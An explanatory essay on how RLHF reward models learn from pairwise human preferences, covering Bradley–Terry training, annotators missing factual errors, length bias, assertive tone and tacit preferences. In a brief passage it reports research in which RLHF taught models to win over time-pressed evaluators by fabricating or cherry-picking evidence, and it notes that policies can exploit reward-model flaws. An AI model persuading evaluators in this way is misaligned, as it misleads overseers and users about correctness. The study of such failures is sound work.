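# Length and factual correctness in reward models trained on unreliable human preferences

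## How a reward model learns from pairwise human judgements

A reward model is a neural network that takes a question and an answer and returns a single number, the answer's score. Developers train it on human comparisons. People read two answers to the same question and mark the better one, and training adjusts the network until the answers people chose tend to score higher than the ones they rejected. Developers then train a language model to produce answers that score highly. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The reward model learns what counts as a good answer from the comparisons, so if the people making them consistently err in one direction, it learns that error too.

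Suppose a person is comparing two answers to a question about when and how the Great Fire of London began. Answer A is one sentence: "The fire began on 2 September 1666 in a bakery on Pudding Lane." Answer B is a full, well-written paragraph covering the bakery, the dry summer, the timber houses, the east wind and the loss of St Paul's Cathedral, but it wrongly dates the fire to September 1665, the year of the plague. The person has another forty pairs to compare that afternoon, doesn't look up the date, and picks B.

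Choosing B is defensible because it explains more than A, and some readers who knew the right date might still find it more useful. But the person who picked B never noticed the wrong date, so they didn't weigh it against the extra detail, and no later step of training will reveal the error.

### From the annotator to the policy

The person who picked B is an *annotator*, and the record that B won is a *preference label*. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) is the best-known account of how such labels are used. The researchers used them to turn OpenAI's GPT-3 into InstructGPT. They hired 40 contractors as annotators and worked in three steps.

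1. Annotators wrote good answers by hand to a set of prompts (a prompt is the user's question or instruction), and the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate them. This took about 13,000 prompts.
2. The annotators ranked several machine-written answers to the same prompt from best to worst. A ranking of four answers amounts to six pairwise comparisons. The researchers trained the reward model on these rankings, which covered 33,000 prompts.
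3. The language model answered 31,000 prompts for which nobody supplied any labels at all. The reward model scored each answer, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. Researchers call the language model in this role the *policy*.

The third step uses human judgement only through the reward model, because people cannot judge everything the policy produces. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) worked with simulated robots and Atari games, and their annotators compared video clips one or two seconds long. A learning system of this kind needs hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, which is too much for people to judge in full. Christiano and colleagues therefore fitted a reward function to comparisons covering less than 1% of what the system did, and used it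 to score the rest. For language models, a reward model fitted to a few tens of thousands of judgements likewise has to score any answer the policy might write.

Developers usually add a brake to the third step. In the notation of Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, the policy maximises

R(x, y) − λ · D_KL(policy ‖ starting model)

Here R(x, y) is the reward model's score for answer y to prompt x. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, D_KL, measures how far the policy's distribution over answers has moved from that of the model it started as, and λ weights this term (0.04 in their standard runs). The penalty discourages the policy from producing strange text that happens to score well. It doesn't measure whether answers are true, and the policy can still raise its score by exploiting flaws in R.

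### The Bradley–Terry model

To train on choices, developers need an assumption that connects a choice to a pair of scores. Nearly everyone starts from the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952:

P(A over B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The reward model gives scores r(A) and r(B) to two answers, A and B, to the same prompt. The probability that an annotator shown both answers chooses A is P(A over B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where the logistic function σ converts any difference in scores into a probability between 0 and 1. The log odds of choosing A over B therefore equal the difference between their scores. If the scores are equal, the probability is 50%. It rises to 73% if A scores one point higher than B, and to 88% if A scores two points higher.

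Christiano and colleagues compare a reward model's scores to Elo ratings in chess, where the gap between two players' ratings predicts how often one beats the other. Only the gap between scores is meaningful, because adding the same constant to every score leaves all the predictions unchanged (Lambert, 2025, in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). A score of 3.2 therefore doesn't show by itself whether an answer is good.

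Training minimises a loss, a number that is large when the predictions are poor. For one labelled pair it is

loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

where "chosen" is the answer the annotator picked, "rejected" is the other one, and log is the natural logarithm. The expression in σ is the probability that the reward model assigned to the choice the annotator really made. If that probability is close to 1, the loss is close to 0; if it is small, the loss is large. Developers average the loss over all the pairs and adjust the network's weights to bring it down. The network itself is usually a language model with one small layer added at the end, which turns its internal representation of the text into a score. According to Lambert, most developers pass over the data only once, to avoid overfitting.

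The fire example shows how training responds to a wrong label. A reward model is built from a language model trained on many texts about history, so suppose it initially favours the correct answer, scoring A at 1.0 and B at 0.5. It then gives the annotator's actual choice, B, a probability of σ(−0.5), or 38%, and the loss is 0.97. To reduce the loss, training raises B's score and lowers A's. The gradient for each score has a magnitude of 0.62, the probability the model had given to A. If further training puts B a full point ahead, the loss drops to 0.31. The reward model has then improved by the only measure in use, although it now prefers the wrong answer. Because all scores come from the same weights, the scores of other answers that resemble B will tend to change as well.

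The year 1666 appears nowhere in this calculation, except as part of the text of the losing answer.

### What a preference label records

A reward model predicts what annotators choose. Christiano and colleagues call theirs a "preference-predictor". Ouyang and colleagues write that their procedure aligns the policy with the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly their annotators and researchers, and they do not claim to have captured human values in general.

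The label also records little about the annotator's judgement. Lambert notes that the chosen answer is often not correct, only better than the alternatives, and that sometimes every answer is wrong. Some early annotators marked their preferences on an eight-point scale, from strongly for one answer to strongly for the other, but training still reduced each mark to a win or a loss. The label also omits the reasons for the choice. Oprea and Bâra (2026), in *Preference learning in shades of gray*, describe an annotator weighing helpfulness, correctness, safety, politeness and clarity at once, while the network receives a single signal. They suspect that such a network may learn superficial patterns, such as a preference for longer or more polite answers.

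A reward model may still carry some information about correctness, because annotators catch many errors and right answers probably win more often than wrong ones. In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model on 5,000 open-ended chat prompts, using a reward model that had no access to reference answers. The language model's accuracy on a standard set of competition mathematics problems rose from 71.6% to 79.2%, compared with 79.8% when it was trained on mathematics prompts with a program that checked the final answers. They tentatively suggest that a strong reward model may encode aspects of correctness and sound reasoning.

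This counts in favour of learned rewards, though it doesn't apply to the Great Fire example. A careful reader can find bad reasoning in a mathematical solution because the steps are written out. Nothing in a fluent paragraph shows that a date is wrong, so the reader has to know that it is wrong already or look it up.

### Random error, systematic error and proxies

Not every wrong label does the same kind of damage, and four terms help to keep the cases apart.

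*Random error* is a labelling mistake unrelated to the content of the answers, such as when an annotator clicks the wrong button or stops reading and guesses. Christiano and colleagues allowed for this in their formula by assuming that annotators respond at random one time in ten, because people occasionally make mistakes even when the right choice is obvious. The predicted probability then becomes 0.9 · σ(r(A) − r(B)) + 0.05, so it never exceeds 95%, however large the difference in reward between the two answers.

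*Systematic error* depends on features of the answers, so it consistently favors the same kind of answer. The annotator who doesn't check dates and finds a detailed paragraph more convincing than a bare sentence will make the same mistake on similar pairs, as will other annotators with the same habits. The one-in-ten allowance doesn't correct for this, because it assumes that errors are equally likely in either direction.

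A *proxy* is a feature that correlates with quality in the data but is not itself quality. Length is an obvious example. Singhal and colleagues acknowledge that rewarding length may be legitimate, because a longer answer may well be more informative. When it is, a reward model that gives credit for length will often agree with the annotators. But the model errs when it gives the same credit to long answers that are uninformative or wrong.

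*Length bias* is a difference in score caused by length when the quality of the content is the same. Suppose two answers give the same correct date and the same cause of the fire, equally clearly, one in twenty words and the other in sixty. A reward model shows length bias if it scores either answer higher because of its length. A correlation between length and score is not enough to establish the bias, because longer answers may score higher for containing more true and useful detail.

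### Where learned rewards are still in use

Developers no longer need annotators for some of what language models do. If a user asks for the sum of all primes below 20, a program can extract the final answer and compare it with 77. If the user asks for a function that computes Fibonacci numbers, a program can run it and check whether the tenth one is 55. Lambert gives these as examples of *verifiable rewards*, which a model receives when its answer passes a check. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, recommends them wherever a task allows, because flattery can't change a test result the way it can change a learned scorer's score. It also acknowledges that open-ended helpfulness mostly can't be checked this way.

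Training for mathematics and code now relies largely on such checks. According to *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026), training for hard mathematical, scientific and programming problems no longer needs a reward model. The survey also explains why developers kept preferences for the final stages. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model trained purely on rule-based rewards, wrote poorly and mixed languages, so its developers used preference-based training, among other methods, to improve the language of its successor.

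Training reports from 2026 show this split between tasks that can be checked and tasks that can't. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) uses rule-based programs to check logic and code, and a reward model for tasks that nothing can verify. That reward model is trained on pairwise preferences with the same log-sigmoid form of loss as above. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) likewise uses test cases for competitive programming and RLHF for chat. Results from Yin and colleagues give a reason to keep the learned reward. The model they trained on chat prompts with a reward model won 61.2% of comparisons on a length-adjusted test of open-ended conversation, against 29.9% for the one they trained on mathematics with a checker. The gap is wide, though the exact figures deserve some caution because another language model judged the comparisons.

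Many reward models are now *generative*, meaning they write an assessment of the two answers before scoring them, whereas older ones return only a number. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) cites several studies in which generative reward models generalise better than plain Bradley–Terry ones. The training data has changed less. *Nemotron 3 Nano* trained its reward model on two collections of human preference data and some synthetic safety examples, and graded it on how well it matched the "ground-truth" rankings and helpfulness scores. For the human data, ground truth means what people preferred. A generative reward model trained on the fire pair would be rewarded for ranking B first, whatever it wrote about the date.

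Factual accuracy falls on both sides of this division. A program can check a bare date against a reference answer. But most questions people ask a chatbot need an answer more like Lambert's other example, an explanation of opportunity cost, where a scorer has to judge accuracy together with clarity, completeness and helpfulness. Detecting factual errors in such answers depends largely on the learned reward.

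This leads to two complaints about learned rewards. One is that they give too much weight to length, so a longer answer scores higher even when the quality of its content is the same. The other is that they give too little weight to correctness, so changing 1666 to 1665 barely moves the score if length and style are held fixed. Either could be true without the other. If a reward model puts B above A, we can't tell from the ranking alone whether it rewarded the extra sentences, failed to penalize the wrong year, or did both, or whether it also gave fair credit for the dry summer and the east wind.

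## What annotators reward and which errors they miss

A reward model that gives too little weight to correctness may have learned this from annotators who did the same. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) examined this possibility in *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard* by asking one group of people how good a set of answers was and a separate group what was wrong with them.

Their first study covered 900 news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides. Four language models wrote most of them, and the rest came from the original datasets. One group of crowdworkers scored each text from 1 to 5 by whatever criteria they thought important. The other group checked each text for ten possible errors, answering yes or no for each. These included refusing a reasonable request, repetition, factual error, and misreporting information from the request, which the researchers call inconsistency.

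Using separate groups matters because looking for errors changes how people score. The error-checkers also gave an overall score at the end, and their scores followed the errors more closely than did those of people who had never seen the list. Like those people, an annotator who simply picks the better of two answers works without the list.

Hosking and colleagues then estimated how many points each error cost. In simplified form, their regression predicts

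overall score ≈ c − w₁ · (refusal) − w₂ · (factual error) − w₃ · (inconsistency) − …

where each error term is 1 if the checkers marked that error and 0 if they didn't, and each weight w is the expected drop in the score. They used a Lasso regression, which sets the weights of weak predictors to zero. Six of the ten errors kept a weight. Refusals cost the most, while factual errors and inconsistency cost much less. The other four errors turned up in fewer than 1% of the texts, so the study says little about them.

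Factual errors may have received a low weight because the scorers noticed false statements and didn't mind them much, or because they never noticed them. The checkers also agreed least about factual errors, at 0.64 on a scale where 1 is perfect, against 0.94 for refusals, and noise of this kind tends to shrink a regression weight. We therefore can't infer from this result how much a factual error lowers a score once the scorer knows about it.

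As a control, the researchers in the same study sometimes showed annotators a text that a model had written for a different request. Annotators rated it below the text it was paired with more than 97% of the time, so nearly all of them were reading. But they also marked these texts as less factual, although their instructions told them to judge the facts regardless of the request. Hosking and colleagues suspect that people first form a general impression, which then affects how they judge each error.

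### Confident answers

In a second study, Hosking and colleagues tested whether the tone of an answer affects which errors people notice. They generated 1,500 new texts, adding one of four style instructions to some of the requests. In some, they asked the model to sound cautious and uncertain, as if it didn't know the topic. In others, they asked for an authoritative and persuasive tone, very simple language, or very technical language. The crowdworkers saw only the resulting answers.

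Telling a model to sound confident might also change how many mistakes it makes, so the researchers carefully checked 300 of the texts themselves. The table gives the share of texts in which the annotators and the researchers each found a factual error.

| Instruction to the model | Crowdworkers | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |
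| Simple language | 5.1% | 25.0% |
| Complex language | 4.4% | 18.6% |

With no instruction, crowdworkers reported errors about a fifth as often as the researchers did, and with assertive answers less than a tenth as often. The two groups' error rates rank the first three rows in opposite orders, with crowdworkers finding the most errors in the cautious answers and the researchers finding the fewest there. The cautious answers tended to be shorter, so they contained fewer statements that could be wrong.

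These crowdworkers' instructions explicitly listed factual errors and told them to check facts on Wikipedia or Google. The annotator in the Great Fire example had no such instructions.

The researchers' column covers three hundred texts over five versions, or about sixty each, so 12.5% and 24.6% correspond to roughly six and fourteen texts. The people checking the texts also knew which hypothesis they were testing. For both reasons, the trend across tones could easily be weaker than it looks. These problems are less likely to explain the general shortfall, which is large in four of the five rows.

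A third group of crowdworkers rated how assertive the answers were. Their ratings correlated with overall quality at 0.68, compared with 0.53 for the complexity of the language. The correlation doesn't show whether an assertive tone makes answers seem good or good answers come across as assertive. The hidden instructions help a little here, because the cautious versions received the lowest quality scores and the assertive ones scored slightly above the ordinary ones. But the instructions changed more than tone. Asked how to make sloe gin, one model under the cautious instruction replied that it didn't know much about that and described how ordinary gin is made, which deserved a lower score whatever its tone.

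Hosking and colleagues also suspected that training on human preferences makes models more assertive. Llama 2, which was trained with RLHF, sounded more assertive than Cohere's Command models at the same rated quality. They call this finding preliminary because the models differed in many other ways. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, saw no rise in a small model's stated confidence when they trained it against a reward model in the usual way. However, their run was short, and a model can sound assertive without stating a high probability that it is right.

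The models in the 2023 study are all old now, and later evidence on human annotators is mostly indirect. Lamparth and colleagues cite two further studies, from 2024 and 2026, in which human raters marked down expressions of uncertainty, and reward models appear to learn the same habit. They also cite Wen and colleagues (2025), who found that RLHF taught models to convince human evaluators working under time limits, partly by fabricating or cherry-picking evidence. Approval rose while correctness barely changed, which fits the older finding well.

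A broader check gives a more mixed result. In *Inverse Constitutional AI* (2024), Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues had a language model propose rules that might explain people's choices, then had GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, apply the rules to thousands of human preference labels. Some labels came from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. Others came from PRISM, a dataset for which crowdworkers in late 2023 rated up to four answers to the same message on a scale from 1 to 100 (*Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, 2026).

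One rule was to choose the answer that takes a definitive stance without nuance. Where it applied, it matched 57% of the Chatbot Arena votes but only 49% of the PRISM choices, no better than chance. PRISM conversations are often about values and controversial topics, where readers may want both sides. Findeis and colleagues add that people may prefer firm answers because models hedge too much.

*Preferred, Not Safer* (2026) reports a starker conflict for clinical questions, where answers that won more pairwise comparisons tended to do worse on the safety-critical parts of a rubric (a written list of scoring criteria). This is evidence against using pairwise preference to measure clinical safety, whoever does the comparing. None of these later studies repeats the comparison of crowdworkers' marks with a careful check, so the size of the gap with current models is unclear.

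### Longer answers

Evidence that people tend to prefer longer answers goes back to early work on RLHF for language models. Stiennon and colleagues (2020) used human comparisons to train models to write summaries. Lamparth and colleagues recount that people's preference for these summaries weakened once the researchers controlled for length.

The preference for longer answers also appears in data that developers have used for training. *Rethinking LLM-based Preference Evaluation* (Hu, Song and colleagues, 2024) compared chosen and rejected answers in 14 common preference datasets and found that the chosen ones were generally longer. *Verbosity Bias in Preference Labeling by Large Language Models* (Saito and colleagues, 2023) mainly studied GPT-4 as a judge, and found that it almost always picked the longer of two answers when their word counts differed greatly. According to Lamparth and colleagues,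 Saito's paper also found a positive correlation between length and human preference in HH-RLHF, a set of comparisons that Anthropic released.

Chatbot Arena offers a view of ordinary users. Its operators rank models with a Bradley–Terry regression on the votes, and their *style control* adds terms for how the answers look. With length alone, the regression becomes

log odds of choosing A = strength(A) − strength(B) + γ · (length of A − length of B)

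Both γ and the model strengths are estimated from the votes. If γ is positive, the longer answer wins more often than the two models' strengths predict, and the adjusted ranking removes that advantage. Lamparth and colleagues report that length was a dominant style factor and that controlling for it substantially reordered the ranking.

Later papers put the lean toward long answers in a single pair at about 57%, a figure that comes from *Inverse Constitutional AI*. One of the rules it tested was to choose the answer that "is overly lengthy and lacks brevity". In Chatbot Arena (5,115 pairs) and PRISM (7,490 pairs), the rule applied to about 97% of pairs. It matched 57.1% of the votes in Chatbot Arena and 57.7% of the choices in PRISM, even though PRISM's creators had instructed the models to keep their answers short. On 648 pairs from AlpacaEval, the rule matched only 52.2%.

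This is close to a dataset's *length-heuristic accuracy*, the share of preference labels predicted correctly by always choosing the longer answer. The difference is that GPT-4o-mini applied the rule by reading the answers rather than counting words. A match doesn't show that annotators followed such a rule, and Findeis and colleagues stress that many different rules could reproduce the same choices.

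Choosing the longer answer in 57% of pairs shows a mild preference for length. In the Bradley–Terry model, this rate corresponds to a score difference of ln(0.571 / 0.429), or about 0.29. A difference of one point would correspond to a rate of 73%.

Other measurements also point to a small effect. In the preference data that Oprea and Bâra analysed, chosen answers were longer by fewer than three words on average, and length alone predicted the winner poorly. *PARIKSHA* (2024), a large multilingual evaluation, found that both people and language-model judges slightly preferred longer answers, and that the preference was slightly stronger among people. It grew with the difference in length but weakened beyond 100 words. The researchers guess that this is because the models, which were weak in some of the languages, filled very long answers with gibberish.

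People also differ in how much detail they want. Findeis and colleagues looked at two groups of PRISM participants whose preferences among models differed from the average. The rules that best explained one group's choices favoured concise answers, while the other group's rules often favoured more detail. The samples were tiny (30 and 80 pairs), but they illustrate how an overall preference of 57% can combine the choices of people who want opposite things.

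### When a longer answer is better

So far nothing shows that the annotators were wrong to prefer length, since the longer answers may simply have been more informative. Hu and colleagues try to separate the amount of information in an answer from its other merits. They assume that the quality of an answer, as a judge perceives it, depends on a sum:

quality ∝ desirability + information mass

Desirability is the probability that the judge accepts the answer. It is defined to be independent of length and covers qualities such as correctness, consistency and the absence of abuse. Information mass is the amount of information in the answer, measured by conditional entropy, which is roughly how much the text contains that couldn't be predicted from the question. Information mass rises with word count.

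To vary desirability alone, Hu and colleagues had GPT-4 write biased, illogical, inconsistent or toxic answers of about the same length as its normal ones. These lost most of their comparisons with the normal answers. Another variant was the normal answer pasted three times, which added length but no information, and it also won less than half the time. To vary the information, they asked GPT-4 for concise or detailed answers. Detailed answers beat normal ones, which beat concise ones.

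These experiments used GPT-4 as the judge, so they support a claim about people only by analogy, but some evidence from people points in the same direction. *Inverse Constitutional AI* includes a rule to choose the answer that contains redundant information. Where the rule applied, it matched only 39.7% of the votes in Chatbot Arena and 35.1% of the choices in PRISM, so people tended to pick the other answer. Hosking and colleagues found that scores rose with length until repetition became a problem. People don't seem to reward extra words when they can see that the words add nothing.

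The decomposition has a serious weakness when it comes to factual accuracy, because entropy doesn't measure truth. "September 1665" adds as much to a paragraph's information mass as "September 1666", and perhaps more, since the wrong year is harder to predict. Hu and colleagues place correctness under desirability, as if it were unrelated to length, but each added claim is another chance to be wrong, as the short, cautious answers in Hosking and colleagues' study illustrate. To a judge who doesn't check facts, an additional sentence appears to add information with almost no risk.

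An annotator makes no error by preferring a longer answer because it contains more true and relevant information. Giving credit for words that add nothing is an error, and this is what length bias means when applied to an annotator. The evidence on redundancy suggests that this error explains less of the length preference than one might think from the 57% figure, although people may be worse at spotting padding that doesn't repeat itself. Giving credit for additional claims that are false is also an error, if the annotator would have withdrawn the credit on learning the truth. This second error appears in the data as a preference for length, but it happens because the annotator missed a mistake.

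The 57% includes all of these in unknown proportions. Style control doesn't separate them either. It removes any advantage associated with length, so a model whose longer answers are more informative loses some of the credit it deserves in the adjusted ranking.

### Experts and their sources

Crowdworkers may miss errors because they lack knowledge or a reason to look. Researchers judging answers in their own field should have both, and they can check any sources the answer cites. Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026) studied two datasets of such judgments in *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*. They used 12,249 comparisons by 102 researchers from SciArena, and 169 from ResearchQA by annotators drawn from a pool of 31 people with PhD-level training. Both groups had access to the cited papers.

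Hou and colleagues fitted an extended Bradley–Terry regression, which predicts which of two answers the expert chose from the differences between them. It estimates each feature's effect with the others held fixed. The figures below show the change, in percentage points, in an answer's chance of being chosen when its lead over the other answer on a feature grows by one standard deviation.

| Feature of the answer | SciArena | ResearchQA |
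|---|---|---|
| Spread of citations over different sources | +1.8 | +11.7 |
| Total number of citations | −3.5 | −6.5 |
| Citations that don't match the reference list | not measured | −10.1 |
| Length | −1.2 (not significant) | +21.4 |
| Content the other answer lacks | +4.2 | not significant |

The SciArena column fits the idea that people want information. The researchers who judged its answers preferred those with more content of their own, and once the regression accounted for that, length made no reliable difference. ResearchQA is evidence against the idea, because length had a larger effect there than any other variable. But the dataset is small, and every comparison in it is between the same two models. If one of them usually writes longer answers and is also better in ways the regression doesn't measure, the regression will attribute that advantage to length.

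Neither dataset recorded whether the experts opened the cited papers. A reader can see every citation feature in the table without reading the cited work, such as an answer's reliance on one source or a citation number with no entry in the reference list. The experts' penalty for mismatched citations is sensible, since a missing entry can be a sign of an invented source, and it shows that they notice more than polish. But they might still miss a real paper cited for something it didn't find. Hou and colleagues warn that experts can judge citations lazily too, and they recommend rubrics and reading tools that bring up the relevant passage.

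### Fatigue and time pressure

There is little direct evidence that annotators miss errors because they are hurried or tired. The explanation is plausible because checking a date takes longer than noticing that a paragraph reads well.

Hosking and colleagues' measurements bear more on effort than on fatigue. Their annotators agreed least about the error that takes the most work to check, and giving people a list of errors made their overall scores depend more on those errors. The pay gives a rough idea of how long they spent. Crowdworkers received £0.60 for checking a pair of texts for errors and £0.30 for scoring a pair, and the median pay was more than £13 an hour. At that rate, a typical worker spent under three minutes checking two texts for a list of errors, and under a minute and a half scoring a pair. In the summarisation task, that time also had to include reading the original news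 article.

That pace leaves little time to look things up, but the study didn't test a longer limit or record whether accuracy fell over a session. Similarly, the evaluators in Wen and colleagues' study made mistakes under a time limit, but the study doesn't show how many of those mistakes the limit caused.

The fullest account of fatigue and strain as a cause is a proposal. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, argue that the same person may judge differently depending on mood, attention and stress. They write the probability of choosing A over B as an average over such states:

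P(A over B) = average over s of σ(r(A | s) − r(B | s))

Here r(A | s) is how good answer A seems to an annotator in state s. If changes in state make a person's judgements vary at random around their usual judgement, they add random error to the labels. If long shifts or distressing material push many annotators' judgements in the same direction for months, the labels will contain a systematic error.

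Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suggest two ways this could happen. Workers may carry over strain from other jobs, such as labelling harmful content, or the material they compare may distress them. They offer five testable predictions and a plan for a pilot study, but no measurements. They acknowledge that most public evidence of psychological strain comes from content moderation, and much less from ranking answers. The usual datasets can't answer the question because they rarely record time on task, breaks or workload.

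A convincing test of whether strained annotators miss more factual errors would assign time limits and workloads at random and plant known errors in the answers. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk expect strained annotators to reward intense emotional validation, and their proposed audit targets that trait. Even a positive result would not show whether tired annotators are more likely to miss a factual error such as a wrong date.

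## Qualities annotators cannot check and qualities they cannot put into words

The annotator who picked the paragraph dating the Great Fire to 1665 could easily have described the mistake, but did not notice it.

Now suppose the same person compares two correct proofs of a theorem and picks the more elegant one, but can't say what makes it elegant. For this person, elegance is an *unarticulated* quality that still influenced their choice, while a wrong date that they miss is an *unperceived* one. The two are easy to confuse because the annotator has nothing useful to write in a comment box in either case. But they affect the labels differently, which matters for the claim that reward models undervalue whatever annotators can't articulate.

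### What reaches the labels

Reward models are trained only on annotators' choices, not on their reasons. If annotators pick the more elegant of two otherwise similar proofs 70% of the time, the score difference that best fits their labels under the Bradley–Terry model is ln(0.7 / 0.3), or about 0.85, whether or not they can define elegance.

If two copies of the paragraph about the fire differ only in the year and nobody checks it, each copy wins half the time, and the reward difference that best fits the labels is zero. If one annotator in ten knows the right year and the other nine guess, the correct copy wins 55% of the time and the best-fitting difference is 0.20. The labels then reflect the error, but far more weakly than its importance to someone who relies on the date would warrant. The same is true of a flawed step in a proof that most annotators can't follow.

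The claim therefore holds for qualities annotators can't perceive, though not because they lack words for them. It doesn't hold in general for qualities they perceive but can't articulate, since their labels contain the preference and a network can learn it from enough examples. This learning can still fail if an easier proxy predicts the same labels, or if developers build the reward from written criteria instead of people's choices.

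### Easier proxies

If the stories people find surprising also tend to be longer, a reward model can fit many labels by scoring length, which is much easier to detect than surprise. The model will look accurate until someone tests it on stories of equal length.

*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) provides some indirect evidence for this, though it didn't test elegance or surprise. Wu trained reward models on Anthropic's HH-RLHF comparisons after swapping the winner and loser in a random share of the pairs. The correlation between an answer's length and its score was 0.16 with the original labels and 0.29 with 30% of the pairs swapped. Random swaps weaken every pattern in the labels, including any preference for length, so the rise suggests that the models lost subtler patterns first.

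*Beyond Correctness* (2025) tests reward models on subtle qualities of writing. Researchers at ByteDance and the open-source community M-A-P collected 1,800 pairs of creative texts in English and Chinese. They removed texts with factual mistakes or bad grammar and excluded pairs with large differences in length. Trained annotators scored the texts for creative quality. Four ordinary, non-generative reward models picked the preferred text 52.7% of the time on average, where guessing would give 50%.

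This evidence is weaker than it seems. The annotators worked from a written rubric after eight hours of training, so somebody had already put much of what they were judging into words. The reward models had also been trained on other people's labels, so their scores show how well that training carried over to creative writing, and a model trained on these annotators' choices might do better. One generative reward model reached 81.8% on the English texts and 73.3% on the Chinese ones, although two others from the same series scored between 50% and 63%. Two of the four ordinary models have identical English scores in seven of the eight genres, which looks like a copying error, so the 52.7% is uncertain.

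Results are better for everyday questions of taste. *User-centric Subjective Leaderboard by Customizable Reward Modeling* (2025) reports accuracies between 60.0% and 68.7% for seven reward models. It also reports only 70–80% agreement among people on such labels, which leaves limited room for improvement.

### How much of a preference fits into words

Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, measured how far written criteria can capture people's preferences. They gathered 2.8 million texts and 317 million human judgements, and set up 42 prediction tasks in seven fields. The judgements were real-world decisions, such as accepting a programmer's change to a project, awarding a paper a prize, or voting for a story on Reddit.

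For a typical task they built three nested models, each adding to what the one before could use:

1. The first uses only programs, which might count the tests that a code change fixes or measure how a story is divided into paragraphs.
2. The second adds written criteria that a language model scores. One criterion for stories is that they read aloud without stumbles.
3. The third, the full model, is a language model trained on the texts themselves and on how people judged them, with the criteria scores as an optional extra.

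The full model is the closest of the three to an ordinary reward model, because it learns from texts and outcomes without needing reasons.

Spangher and colleagues compare the models by AUC, the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen preferred text above a randomly chosen text that people passed over. Chance is 0.5. The share of the predictable preference that the criteria miss is

relative articulability gap = (AUC of full model − AUC with criteria) / (AUC of full model − 0.5)

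For story votes, this is (0.792 − 0.665) / (0.792 − 0.5), or 43%. The table shows one task from each field.

| What the models predicted | Programs | Programs and criteria | Full model | Share the criteria miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Votes for answers on Stack Overflow (code) | 0.638 | 0.710 | 0.728 | 8% |
| Whether a US agency responded to a public comment | 0.711 | 0.791 | 0.832 | 12% |
| Most-read BBC articles | 0.672 | 0.778 | 0.823 | 14% |
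| Votes for jokes on Reddit | 0.634 | 0.721 | 0.760 | 15% |
| Votes for answers on Math Stack Exchange | 0.575 | 0.640 | 0.688 | 26% |
| Citations of machine-learning papers | 0.695 | 0.724 | 0.888 | 42% |
| Votes for stories on Reddit | 0.609 | 0.665 | 0.792 | 43% |

The results for jokes surprised the researchers, who had expected humour to be among the hardest fields to describe. The gaps were smallest where experts picked a few winners and largest where crowds voted, and they tended to grow with the number of people involved in a decision (rank correlation 0.46).

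In mathematics, programs that checked correctness barely predicted which answer the person asking would accept (an AUC of at most 0.55), while written criteria about clear and complete reasoning predicted it better (about 0.65). The people asking may have missed mistakes, but it's also possible that most of the answers were correct or that the programs checked them poorly.

### Whether the gap is real

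A poor search for criteria would also produce a gap. Spangher and colleagues used several algorithms that study labelled examples and propose criteria, and then estimated the value of the criteria still missing with a method that ecologists use to count unseen species:

remaining gain ≤ G · μ / (1 − μ)

G is the improvement from the search so far, and μ is the estimated chance that the next proposal will be new. For story votes, G was 0.015 and μ was 0.37, so further searching should add at most about 0.009.

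The bound is less reliable than it sounds. The researchers tested it by cutting earlier searches short and checking whether the later gains stayed within it. According to their appendix, the gains did so in 18 of 30 cases, but according to a footnote in the main text, they did so in all 30. The researchers therefore also calculated a stricter bound that includes criteria found by other published methods. This reduces the gap for story votes from 43% to 27% and the average gap over 13 tasks from 38% to 21%, but the gap disappears on only two of the tasks.

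The full model might also be relying on features that have little to do with quality, such as an answer's position on the page. In their strictest check, the researchers statistically removed from its scores everything that a list of such features could predict. For stories, the list had 70 entries, including short paragraphs and the amount of dialogue punctuation. After this adjustment, the full model still beat the criteria on only three of 13 tasks, clearly on stories and citations and narrowly on the third.

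Spangher and colleagues point out that the check removes too much, because "a longer story can be better and longer". Style control on Chatbot Arena has the same problem. The other ten tasks therefore remain unresolved, and some of what looks like taste that annotators can't put into words in those tasks could be a response to length or formatting.

Even where the gap remains, Spangher and colleagues don't claim to have proved that it is *tacit knowledge*, the philosopher Michael Polanyi's term for what people know but can't tell. They tested other explanations and found that none accounted for it. No expert wrote a rubric specifically for the study, and a good one might capture more. Two people who read texts with large gaps could name some qualities the texts shared, such as clear writing, a twist or a new idea, but struggled to describe them in enough detail for a language model to score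 them.

### Rewards built from written criteria

If developers score answers only against a list of criteria, a quality missing from the list adds nothing to the score unless it correlates with one that is listed. Spangher and colleagues took groups of texts from which people had chosen some and not others, and had the criteria-based model and the full model each pick a favourite. The full model matched people's choices more often in 13 of 16 tasks. When the two models disagreed about stories, readers had chosen the full model's pick 1.5 times as often as the criteria-based model's. For citations, the ratio was 4.4.

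They then had language models write new answers and stories, and ranked them with both models. On average, the full model's top-ranked text was at about the 70th percentile of the criteria-based ranking, while the criteria-based model's top-ranked text was at only about the 60th percentile of the full model's ranking. Choosing by the full model therefore did less harm to the qualities the criteria reward than choosing by the criteria did to the qualities the full model had learned to reward.

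For one prompt about a necromancer, the criteria favoured a scene with plenty of dialogue and rising tension, while the full model favoured a quiet first-person account with a distinctive voice.

Spangher and colleagues compare this to Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good one once people optimise for it. The evidence for that is still weak. Nobody trained a policy on either model, and no human readers judged the new texts, so both rankings could be wrong.

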